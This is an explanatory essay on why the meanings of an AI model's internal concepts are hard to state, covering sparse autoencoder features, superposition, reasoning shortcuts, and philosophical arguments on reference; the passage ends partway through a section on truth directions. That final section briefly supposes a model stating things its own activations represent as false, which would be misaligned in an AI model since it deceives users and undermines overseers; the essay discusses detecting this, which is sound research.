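# Why it is hard to state what an AI model's internal concepts mean

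## What an internal concept is and what stating its meaning would take

An artificial neural network computes its output from its input through a long chain of simple arithmetic. An automatic training procedure sets the weights, the numbers that govern this arithmetic, by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. During training, the network comes to sort its inputs by internal patterns, some of which correspond to things people have words for, such as a colour, a language or a well-known bridge. An internal concept is what such a pattern stands for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for these patterns, usually report one by attaching a few words to it.

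It is hard to tell whether a description of an internal concept is right, even with full access to the model. In Harvard's interview *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies networks that process images, prefers "glass box" to "black box" because all the weights are in plain view, but "we just don't know what it means yet". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a reusable unit of information recognisable across different contexts, and allows for concepts that have no natural description in any human language.

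### The parts that researchers read and change

When a network processes an input, each of its parts computes a number or a list of numbers, called its activation. A neuron is a part that computes a single number. In a common design, it multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero (a step called ReLU). A language model computes activations at every layer for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

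A direction is a fixed weighted combination of activations. Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations 3, 1 and 0 for some input, and a direction has weights 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The direction's strength for that input is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The name comes from geometry, because the three activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and the weighted sum measures how far the point lies along an arrow. A single neuron is the direction that gives that neuron's activation a weight of 1 and all others 0.

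In some parts of a network, there is no more reason to study individual neurons than any other direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the list of numbers that a language model assigns to each word. If researchers apply the same reversible linear transformation to every list and build its inverse into the weights that follow, the model computes exactly what it did before, although every coordinate has changed. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions that they take to stand for one thing the network tracks.

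A probe finds such a direction using labeled examples. To look for sentiment, researchers collect the activations for a set of sentences, label each sentence as positive or negative, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about sentiment, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that refuses some requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may or may not help produce it.

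A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained, without labels, to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features. The second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input, and researchers hope that each remaining feature will stand for something recognisable.

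Researchers use probes and autoencoders only to read a model's activations. In steering, they change an activation, for instance by holding a feature at several times its normal strength, and watch how the output changes.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responds to both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them in overlapping directions.

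*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two activations, which may be negative, represent three features called rock, paper and scissors. The features lie in a plane with 120 degrees between each pair. Rock is at (0.5, 0.87), paper is at (0.5, −0.87) and scissors is at (−1, 0). We read how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the feature's matching coordinate and adding the results. If only scissors is present, at strength 1, the activations are −1 and 0. Scissors then correctly reads as 1, but rock and paper each read as −0.5, although neither is present.

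| Present at strength 1 | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Rock reads | Paper reads | Scissors reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Paper | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Scissors | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Rock and paper | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These false readings are called interference. When only one feature is present, they are all negative, so a ReLU at the read-out removes them by turning −0.5 into zero. But when rock and paper are both present, each reads at half its true strength, and when all three features are present, the activations cancel and the network loses all information about them. The arrangement therefore works well only if each feature is rarely present.

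Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in small networks trained on artificial data. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were always present, it kept only the two most important. When the five features were equally important and each was present only 5% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle.

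The first activation in the table rises by the same amount for rock and paper and falls for scissors. The second rises for rock, falls for paper, and doesn't change for scissors. Neither activation has a simple description, but all three features do, which is the argument for interpreting directions rather than individual activations.

A list of directions can still leave out part of what the features mean. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons why features might overlap. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" may share dimensions merely because they rarely come up together, in which case the overlap is just a way to fit in more features, and one would like to undo it. The days of the week may share a subspace because the network uses their cyclic order. Their arrangement is then part of what the features mean, and describing the seven days separately would miss it.

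Superposition also remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since other researchers have produced them in networks with no more features than neurons. They also note that methods such as sparse autoencoders can return interpretable features even without superposition.

### One feature and three questions

The best-known feature comes from a language model that is by now history, Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company Anthropic released in March 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations halfway through the model. The largest had a list of about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300, on average, were active on any one token. Entry 31,164,353 is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. If x is the list of activations at the middle layer,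 the encoder computes the feature's strength as

f(x) = ReLU(w · x + b)

where w is a learned list of weights and b a learned constant. No bridge appears in the formula. The researchers supplied the label, and it can be right or wrong in three different ways, because one can ask what switches the unit on, what the unit causes, and what it is about.

There is good evidence about what activates the feature. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge. It fires on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 activations from 0, if the label was irrelevant to the text, to 3, if it cleanly identified the text. Where the feature fired strongly, the text matched the label. Weaker activations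 included references to related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. The researchers found it harder to check whether the feature fires on every text about the bridge, because an unbiased sample of such texts is hard to generate.

To test what the feature causes, the researchers steered the model by holding the feature at ten times its maximum value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Because this value is far outside the range they had observed, the result tells us more about what the feature can do when forced than about what it normally does. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) ran similar experiments on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. They reproduced basic steering but found it fragile, because the effect depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context.

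What the unit is about is a separate question, as its weak activations show. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for these without choosing one. The strength of an activation may indicate confidence that the bridge is present. A weak response to another San Francisco landmark would then be a low-confidence detection of the bridge, and the label would stand. Strength could instead measure how central an example is, in which case the unit is about a family of landmarks, with the bridge as the central example. Or the weak responses may be meaningless interference, like the false readings in the triangle but with the opposite sign. These three explanations all fit the same record of activations, but they support different descriptions of the unit.

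Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask what makes an internal state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. It could be the state's relation to inputs, its effect on behaviour, the training examples, its relations to other internal states, or some mixture. Philosophers call an account that answers such questions a theory of content.

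Ronge and colleagues adopt, as a working hypothesis, a two-part test from the philosopher Freiesleben. Under this test, a part of a model represents a concept if it activates when instances of the concept appear in the input, and if manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction. The test is workable, but it struggles with concepts that nearly always appear together. On English text alone, for example, a unit could represent either the Golden Gate Bridge or the English phrase "Golden Gate Bridge". The foreign-language and image results count heavily against the phrase, so further tests do narrow the candidates, but it is less clear whether they ever leave exactly one. Joshi and colleagues think that the meaning of a feature stays open even with both kinds of evidence, because a description that predicts activations establishes only a correlation and steering establishes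 only the effect of an intervention.

### What a formal specification looks like

The strictest way to state a concept's meaning is a formal specification, a statement in mathematical or logical language that determines, for every case, whether the concept applies. For example, a list of n numbers is sorted exactly when the number in position i is no greater than the number in position i + 1, for every i from 1 to n − 1. The list 2, 5, 5, 9 meets this condition, but 2, 9, 5 does not, because 9 is greater than 5. Checking the condition takes no judgement and no knowledge of what the numbers are for.

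"This image shows a pedestrian" has no such formula over pixels. Pedestrians appear in every posture and light, half hidden behind vans or pushing prams, though that variety alone might only make the formula long. The worse problem is that the pixels don't determine whether an image shows a pedestrian. A photograph of a person at the kerb and a photograph of a life-size mannequin could match pixel for pixel, and only the first shows a pedestrian, so no rule that uses only pixels can classify both correctly. A trained pedestrian detector is itself a formula over pixels, but it specifies when the detector fires, and detectors make mistakes. Calling something a mistake already requires a grasp of "pedestrian" that did not come from the formula.

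Computer code is closer to the sorted list, and Templeton and colleagues studied it because it allows precise statements. One of their features fires on the name of a function that adds its inputs, but not when the function multiplies them. It also fires on a function that does no adding itself but calls another that does. "This function returns the sum of its inputs" has a formal specification, but that doesn't prove that the feature tracks this concept. Proving it would require showing that the feature fires on every such function and on nothing else, which a handful of examples cannot do.

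Their code-error feature shows how a description changes as tests come in. It fired on a misspelt variable in Python, which suggested a Python feature, but it also fired on the same mistake in the languages C and Scheme. It did not fire on the same misspelling in English prose. Later tests showed that it also fired on division by zero and invalid inputs. The researchers settled on "a broad variety of errors in code", and added that other features probably respond to other kinds of error.

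### The exact formula and the missing statement

A neural network's weights give an exact formula for every unit, so the common claim that nobody knows what a network computes is false if taken literally. For the bridge feature, we can start from ReLU(w · x + b), replace x with the arithmetic of the layers that produce it, and continue down to the tokens. The result is one enormous expression that determines how strongly the feature fires on any text. It even meets the definition of a formal specification, for the concept "whatever switches this unit on".

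A person deciding whether to trust the model can do little with an expression that long, and it contains only tokens and numbers, with no mention of bridges, cities or tourists. They need a statement that is short enough to hold in mind and refers to things outside the network. It should also be correct for cases that nobody has tried yet.

"References to the Golden Gate Bridge" is brief and refers to things in the world. It describes the strong activations accurately but the weak ones only roughly. Adding clauses for other landmarks, similar bridges and the occasional monument would make it more accurate but longer, and with enough of them it would be no more useful than the formula. Some units may have no description that is both accurate and short enough to be useful. The bridge feature is also a favourable case, since Templeton and colleagues picked it for its straightforward interpretation.

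### What "feature" means in current papers

Loose vocabulary makes all of this harder to discuss, and "feature" is the worst offender. Elhage and colleagues conceded in 2022 that a satisfactory definition was hard to find, and they worked with a provisional one that appeals to the neurons of a sufficiently large model. The word now covers at least the following:

- a single neuron, mostly in early work;
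- a direction in activation space that corresponds to an interpretable concept, as in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026);
- a unit of a sparse autoencoder, which Joshi and colleagues call the dominant current usage and which Ronge and colleagues adopt;
- a node in a circuit, that is, in a subnetwork that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour;
- any subspace of the activations, be it a line, a plane or something larger, which is the usage of Joshi and colleagues themselves and leaves open whether the subspace means anything;
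- a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and also has a causal bearing on it, the definition that Barez and colleagues give;
- a human-interpretable property that the activations encode, as in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025).

Williams and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to conflating vehicle and content, which philosophers distinguish. The vehicle is the internal item that represents something, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of the entries in the list are vehicles, and the property in the last entry is a content. The difference matters when someone reports that a model "has a Golden Gate Bridge feature". If any subspace counts as a feature, having one is trivial, and the only substantive claim is that the label is correct. Under Barez and colleagues'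 definition, calling something a feature already implies claims about when the unit activates and what happens when someone changes it.

Researchers now routinely find the vehicles of a model's concepts, meaning the internal states that carry them, but they disagree about what those states mean. They hold five competing views on whether anyone can state that meaning. One is that part of a model's meaning can never be formalised, so formal methods can capture only the rest. A more radical view is that the network's internals do not determine what they mean, so several incompatible descriptions can fit the same weights equally well. Some researchers reject both views and hold that meaning can be defined mathematically, and that the work is to find the right definition and check networks against it. Others think the obstacle is vocabulary, because networks form concepts of their own that human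 languages have no words for. Many who label features professionally assume that plain language is enough, provided that someone tests the description against what the unit does.

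## The view that part of the meaning cannot be formalised

Alexander Raikov, of the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, thinks that an AI model has two kinds of meaning and that formal methods can fully capture only one of them. He set out this position in his book *Cognitive Semantics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and *Human-Machine Duality* (Raikov and Pirani, 2022) bases a design proposal on it. The position combines a claim about physics with the more ordinary claim that most concepts people use have no definition. The ordinary claim has far better evidence and doesn't depend on the one about physics.

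### Raikov's two kinds of semantics

Denotative semantics, the kind that can be formalised, is the mapping between a model and the things it is about. In a model of a city's tourist trade, one variable might stand for hotel rooms and another for visitors. In *Formalized Semantics*, Raikov (2021) describes the building blocks of denotative semantics as usually discrete objects that thinking produces, and adds that nobody can fully formalise the thinking itself.

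Cognitive semantics, the other kind, concerns thoughts, feelings and emotions. Raikov and Pirani mostly have strategic meetings in mind, where people often don't say plainly what they think or feel. For example, an official who argues for more hotel rooms may mainly want to outdo a rival department, but the minutes will record only the argument about rooms. Raikov and Pirani argue that data consist of signs, however much data there is, so a model built from data has only denotative semantics. They accept, though, that data carry numerical traces of people's mental lives. *Accelerating human–computer interaction through convergent conditions for LLM explanation* extends the argument to language models and concludes that GPT-style systems cannot take cognitive semantics into account.

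The distinction also affects what counts as an explanation of an AI system. Raikov (2022) writes in *Субъектность объяснимого искусственного интеллекта* ("Subjectivity of Explainable Artificial Intelligence") that people can check a formal explanation, for instance by going through the network layer by layer and reconstructing the chain of causes. They can judge a non-formal explanation only by interpreting it, and a user may reject one because she understands the question differently.

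Raikov and Pirani conclude that AI systems should be designed so that people supply the cognitive semantics and machines handle the denotative part. In practice, this means running meetings in a particular way. In their example of planning Moscow's tourism strategy, participants listed more than 65 factors, kept 15, rated how important each was and how they affected one another, and checked the resulting model against relevant data. This took four hours, compared with a baseline of 35 brainstorming sessions. The method may well be a good way to run a meeting, but quick agreement isn't evidence that the participants' unspoken thoughts have a kind of meaning that can't be expressed mathematically. Raikov and Pirani themselves say that the method took cognitive semantics into account only indirectly.

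They also give axioms for the part they call non-formalisable, which is odd. They match cognitive semantics to a mathematical category with infinitely many elements that satisfy conditions from topology, one of which is that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. They use category theory and topology because these describe how objects relate without describing each object's inner logical structure. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but using it still formalises cognitive semantics, at a more abstract level. The axioms leave out the detailed content of a particular thought, but they don't show that it has to be left out.

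### The claim about physics

Raikov ties cognitive semantics to non-local, subatomic and relativistic effects, which he thinks neither logic nor deep neural networks can fully capture. Raikov and Pirani point out that a human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons but about 10²⁶ atoms, and that atoms fluctuate, respond to fields and can become entangled with atoms outside the brain. Measurements on entangled particles match, however far apart the particles are, in ways that no instructions carried by each particle separately could produce. Raikov and Pirani suggest that such links may underlie insight and the unconscious, and they liken the collapse of a quantum state to the moment someone suddenly sees the answer to a problem. They expect that a future AI model will need to be a twin of the thing it models, down to the subatomic level.

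There is little evidence for this. Raikov and Pirani describe no experiment in which entanglement affects a thought. *Entanglement of Thought* (Raikov, 2021) says only that quantum methods "seem to be promising", and the joint paper ends by acknowledging that its claims still need supporting research. The paper on language models cites the BIG Bell Test, an experiment published in 2018 in which volunteers' choices determined what physicists measured on entangled systems in laboratories. That experiment is good evidence about those systems, but it didn't examine the volunteers' brains.

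Raikov and Pirani's physics also has difficulties. They write that particles in the brain communicate with distant ones, but later accept the standard view that entanglement transmits no information. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that delicate quantum states in the brain would break down far faster than neurons fire.

Even if thought does depend on entanglement, it doesn't follow that thought cannot be formalised, because quantum mechanics is itself a mathematical theory. Raikov and Pirani list the equations they would use to describe thought as a field. Simulating a quantum brain might take an impractical amount of computation, but that is a separate problem from formalising it.

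Even if the brain relied on quantum effects, that wouldn't explain why the units of a neural network are hard to describe. These networks normally run on digital chips, which engineers design so that quantum fluctuations don't disturb the arithmetic. The weights and the input determine each activation, apart from small rounding differences. If the formula for a unit's activation leaves out part of the unit's meaning, that part must lie in how people understand the unit or in how the unit relates to the world.

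### Concepts without definitions

Doubts about whether anyone can formalise what words mean need not rely on physics. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Chess has a winner, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it doesn't win anything. Patience has no opponent, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any skill. He concluded that games resemble one another as family members do. Some relatives share a build and others a way of walking, but no single trait has to be common to all of them.

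Philosophers have tried to refute Wittgenstein's claim that the word "game" has no single definition. Bernard Suits proposed that playing a game means voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles, which fits golf better than ring-a-ring-a-roses. Such attempts make it hard to be sure that any particular word has no definition. But most everyday words still lack a definition that people agree on, and people use them without trouble.

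In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. For instance, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. A definition only determines what belongs to the category, so it doesn't predict these differences by itself. But a category with more and less typical members can still have a definition. Later experimenters found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they know the exact definition of "odd number".

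George Lakoff's *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987) explained such effects by the way people live. A bachelor is supposedly an unmarried man, but it sounds wrong to call the Pope one. Lakoff argued that the definition assumes a simplified picture of society, in which men of a certain age are expected to marry, and that the Pope doesn't fit this picture. His approach is also called cognitive semantics, but it doesn't involve subatomic effects. *Cognitive semantics and artificial intelligence* (Kuznetsov, 2012) gives its central thesis, that human cognitive structures depend on the senses and on physical and social experience, and discusses how AI could apply these ideas. On this account, a definition may fail because it leaves out experience that speakers take for granted. That is a reason to add the experience to the model, and it gives no reason to think this can't be done.

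### How many meanings a common noun has

Even without a definition, people might share the meaning of a word because they learned it from similar examples. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether people share meanings in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*. They assigned each of 1,799 people in the United States one animal or one politician. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Participants saw each question twice, and each time they also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with their answer.

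People gave the same answer on both occasions 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing. But two people picked at random agreed on only 50% of the questions, on average.

To estimate how many versions of a concept lay behind the answers, the researchers sorted people into clusters with a statistical model that weighs simplicity against fit. Before the model sees any answers, it gives a grouping of n people into clusters of sizes x₁, x₂, …, xₖ the probability

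(x₁ − 1)! × (x₂ − 1)! × … × (xₖ − 1)! / n!

For four people in a single cluster this is 3!/4! = 1/4. If each person has their own cluster, it is 1/24, so a single shared concept starts out more probable. The answers then raise or lower the probability of each grouping. People in the same cluster should answer alike, apart from about as much inconsistency as individuals showed when they answered the same question again. The model therefore adds a cluster only when the differences between people are too systematic to be noise.

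With about 100 people per word, the study found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. It also estimated how many versions it had missed, using a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If 100 people fall into ten clusters, of which four have one member and two have two, the basic formula adds about 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 unseen versions. A refined formula put the totals in the population at roughly 5 to 50, and the study's main conclusion is that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

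These counts include rare versions, so the chance that two people share a concept matters more in practice. That chance ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. Marti and colleagues conclude that most people one meets will have a different concept, which is right for the politicians but too strong for an animal with a chance near 70%.

The participants were mostly unaware of the variation. They expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them when actual agreement was anywhere from roughly 0% to 80%. Most thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody had given the same answer.

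In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features, and the researchers found similar numbers of versions, from 6 to 11 for animals. Participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but disagreed about whether they are graceful. The researchers acknowledge that this could be a disagreement about the word "graceful" rather than about seals.

The results also don't show that people apply these nouns to different things. Two people could disagree about whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch, perhaps because one was thinking of body shape and the other of being warm-blooded, and still point to the same birds when asked for finches. People can often coordinate without having the same concept, as *Avoiding Conflict* argues in its discussion of how speakers do this. The experiments do show that the associations and comparisons people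 attach to a common noun vary from person to person, and that people underestimate how much.

### A mathematical model without a definition

A concept without a definition can still have a mathematical model. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors treats things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as size, hue or temperature, and a concept as a region of that space. For natural concepts he requires the region to be convex, so that anything between two members is also a member. One way to get such regions is to start with a typical example of each concept and assign every new thing to the concept whose example is nearest.

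For example, suppose one speaker's typical cup is 8 cm high and 8 cm wide, and their typical bowl is 6 cm high and 16 cm wide. A new vessel is 7 cm high and 11 cm wide. Its distance from the typical cup is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2, and its distance from the typical bowl is √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1, so the speaker should call it a cup, though not a very typical one. A second speaker has the same typical cup, but their typical bowl is 13 cm wide instead of 16. The vessel's distance from the typical bowl is now √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, so this speaker should call it a bowl.

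The model contains no list of conditions that all cups meet, yet it classifies every vessel and rates how typical each one is. It also allows two speakers to disagree. Marti and colleagues recount that the linguist William Labov observed something similar in the 1970s. People drew the boundary between cups and bowls at different heights and widths, and disagreed more about atypical vessels. Once someone has fixed the dimensions and the typical examples, the model meets the standard of a formal specification, since it settles every case except exact ties. So the fact that a concept has no definition does not show that nobody can formalise it.

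The model may still be wrong about a given concept. Height and width are obvious dimensions for cups, but there is no agreed set for "game" or "justice", and with enough freedom to choose dimensions one could fit almost any pattern of use. The nearest-example rule also can't settle whether the Pope counts as a bachelor unless someone adds the social background that Lakoff described. These problems are serious, but they are ordinary ones in finding a good model.

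The part of the view that holds up concerns descriptions. The weights give an exact formula for a unit, but researchers describe its meaning in words, which other people may understand differently. Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature "a broad variety of errors in code". A reader could reasonably ask whether that covers a program that runs normally but returns the wrong answer, or a variable that the programmer defined but never used. Two readers who interpret the label differently will make different predictions about when the feature fires. If one of those predictions is wrong, it isn't obvious whether the label is inaccurate or the reader misunderstood it.

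Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by adding examples and borderline cases to the label, and for code they can sometimes replace the word "error" with a precise test. If they are similar to the participants in Marti and colleagues' study, they are likely to underestimate the need to do this.

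## The view that a network's internals do not fix what they mean

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that a network's weights and activations don't single out one meaning for its internal concepts. Two people can agree about everything that happens inside a network and still disagree about what a label means. The usual cause is a poorly worded label, but on this view more careful wording wouldn't help. The view is right about the internals taken alone. However, a network also has inputs, a training history and users, and these rule out most of the rival descriptions, though not always the ones that matter.

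### A network that swaps 0 and 1

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network, which recognises things, with a program, which reasons about them. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The network receives images of two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and outputs a digit for each image. A fixed program then computes the XOR of the two outputs, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In training, the system receives the correct XOR for each pair of images, but not the digit each image shows.

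Suppose the network outputs 1 for every image of a 0, and 0 for every image of a 1. Mislabeling both digits this way doesn't change whether they match, so the final answer is always right.

| Images show | Correct XOR | Swapped outputs | XOR of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained the system 20 times. It learned to compute XOR every time, but in 11 runs it did so with the digits swapped. More examples of the same kind wouldn't have corrected this, because both solutions fit them perfectly.

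Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call such a solution a reasoning shortcut and show how to count them. They start with every rule α that could turn the true concepts into the ones the network outputs, and keep the rules that lead to the right answer on all the training data. If β is the program, they keep α when β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination of true concepts g in the data. One of the remaining rules is the intended one, and the others are shortcuts.

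If the same network handles both images, it can follow only four rules: keep the digits, swap them, always output 0, or always output 1. The two constant rules fail because they make every XOR 0, so swapping is the only shortcut. If the network could treat each pair of images as a whole, it could map each of the four pairs to either of the two pairs with the same XOR. That gives 2⁴ = 16 solutions, of which 15 are shortcuts.

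Small changes to the task can remove the ambiguity. With three digits, the program checks whether the number of 1s is odd. Swapping 0 and 1 in every position now fails, because it turns 0, 0, 0 into 1, 1, 1 and changes the answer. Marconato and colleagues tested three kinds of system on a three-digit version, feeding in the digits directly rather than as images. Every system that solved the task had learned a shortcut, but none learned one once the researchers made the systems treat the digits separately. Adding a second task also helped. Systems trained only on sums of handwritten digits scored about 0 out of 100 for identifying the digits, but they scored at least 98 when trained on sums and products together.

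A system can at least represent the ambiguity that remains. When the two digits differ, a model from van Krieken and colleagues gives probability ½ to "0 and 1" and ½ to "1 and 0". A model that judges the two digits independently can't do this. If it is unsure about both, it has to give each of the four pairs probability ¼, so it gives the correct XOR answer a probability of only ½.

The XOR case supports the view less than it seems to. Both readings fit the program and the training answers, but anyone can show the network a picture of a 0 and see it output 1. This shows what the output tracks and leaves open only what to call it. If the researchers swapped the names of the two outputs, the system would identify digits correctly with no change to its weights.

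Names matter once other people rely on them, though. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car programmed to stop for pedestrians or red lights. If its red-light output also fires for pedestrians, the car still stops whenever it should. But if someone adds a rule that the car may proceed in an emergency as long as there are no pedestrians, a car that has classified pedestrians as a red light may drive on.

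### A network whose computation is fully known

Such ambiguities may arise only because training is messy. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) chose the weights of two small networks by hand instead of training them. Each network takes the coordinates x and y of a point and computes which quarter of the plane the point is in. One network has four neurons in its first layer, which detect positive x, negative x, positive y and negative y. The other has only three, which mix the two coordinates.

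Bleher says a neuron that computes ReLU(x) has one meaning and one that computes ReLU(x + y) is polysemantic, since either x or y can make it fire. But Bleher concedes in a footnote that this assumes the signs of x and y are the relevant features. If the inputs came in a rotated coordinate system, the same weights would support the opposite reading. Bleher concludes that "any assignment of semantics is necessarily ours".

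For example, if x and y are the profits of two shops, an accountant who thinks shop by shop will say that the neuron ReLU(x) detects a profit at the first shop and that ReLU(x + y) mixes the two shops. The owner may think instead in terms of the total, t = x + y, and the gap, d = x − y. For her, ReLU(x + y) is ReLU(t), which detects an overall profit, and ReLU(x) is the mixture, because x = (t + d)/2.

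The accountant and the owner always make the same predictions about when each neuron fires, and disagree only about which quantities are basic. The task gives some reason to side with the accountant, because the signs of x and y determine the right answer. But someone who saw only the first layer's weights wouldn't have that reason.

Bleher had hoped to identify polysemantic neurons from their causal effects, by suppressing groups of neurons and recording which others changed. But in the network with mixed coordinates, the neuron that belonged to the most groups represents a single quarter of the plane, while the six neurons that mix the coordinates belonged to fewer groups. One could call the quarter-plane neuron polysemantic relative to the features that the first layer detects, but this would mean changing the choice of features to suit the result.

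### Why structure does not settle reference

Philosophers made arguments of this kind long before anyone tried to interpret neural networks. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" and "brief stage in a rabbit's life" also fit, because those are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, since pointing at one is pointing at all of them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she has to translate "same". If she translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", then "rabbit part" fits the answers as well as "rabbit" does. Quine concludes that there is no fact about which translation is right, even given all the facts of physics.

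Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that the way words combine narrows what they could mean. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, people should be willing to apply "white gavagai" to a brown rabbit with one white foot. A defender of Quine can adjust the translation of "white" as well, but the translations become more and more contrived.

Quine's rival interpretations wouldn't worry someone deciding whether to trust a model. If reading a unit as "rabbit" and reading it as "undetached rabbit parts" predict the same firing on every input, choosing the wrong one does no harm. Rival interpretations are a concern when their predictions match on every case anyone has tried but differ on a later one.

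The mathematician Max Newman raised a different difficulty in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that science can reveal only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things whose nature we don't know. Newman objected that claims about structure alone convey almost no information, because we can define relations that give any structure to any collection with enough things in it. Suppose one neuron excites a second, which excites a third, and someone claims that they stand for rain, wet roads and accidents because those also form a chain. A teaspoon, Paris and the number 7 form a chain too if we define a relation that holds only from the teaspoon to Paris and from Paris to 7.

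The natural answer is to allow only real relations, such as causation. Rain causes wet roads, and nothing comparable links the teaspoon to Paris. But then meaning depends mostly on which relations are allowed, and very little on structure alone. This matters for neural networks because, as Williams and colleagues point out, one family of theories explains content by a structural match between a system's internal states and something outside it. Causal abstraction, a test of whether a network computes as a stated algorithm does, has the same problem if it allows any mapping between the two.

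Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) applies a similar idea to language. The sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is in California" stays true if we swap what the names "Golden Gate Bridge" and "Eiffel Tower" refer to, and also let "is in California" apply to a thing whenever its partner in the swap is in California. The sentence is then about the Eiffel Tower, and it is true because the tower's partner, the bridge, is in California. We can reinterpret a whole language this way without changing the truth of any sentence. So even a complete list of true sentences wouldn't determine what the words refer to, which seems to be a problem for a model that has learned only from text.

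One might reply that "Golden Gate Bridge" refers to the bridge because the bridge causes people to use the name. Putnam answered that we can reinterpret the word "causes" too. David Lewis pointed out in 1984 that this misunderstands the proposal, which is that the causal connection itself fixes reference, whether or not anyone states a theory about it. Lewis seems right, and a text-trained model does have such a connection to the bridge, though it runs through the people who wrote the text.

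Any theory that defines content by causes risks making error impossible, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. In examples like those Jerry Fodor discussed in the 1980s, someone sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". If a thought is about whatever causes it, this one is about horses or cows on dark nights, and the person hasn't made a mistake. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature raises the same problem because it responds weakly to other landmarks. If the feature is about whatever triggers it, none of these responses is a mistake.

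Fodor's solution was that one causal link depends on the other. Cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, so if horses stopped causing them, cows would stop too, whereas horses would still cause them even if cows didn't. This idea depends on what would happen if the links were different, which is hard to establish for a person. For a network, one could at least try retraining it without the bridge and see whether the response to other landmarks remains.

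### What a truth direction tracks

The same problem arises in practice when researchers look for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Such a direction would help catch a model that states something its own activations represent as false. But in most text, several other properties go along with truth, and the direction could track any of them. One is what a character in the text believes, which can differ from the truth if, for example, the character is Alice, who knows botany but thinks the Moon landings were a hoax.

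| Statement | True | Widely believed | Alice believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | yes | yes |
| Botanists classify bananas as berries | yes | no | yes |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | no | yes | no |
| Nobody has ever walked on the Moon | no | no | yes |

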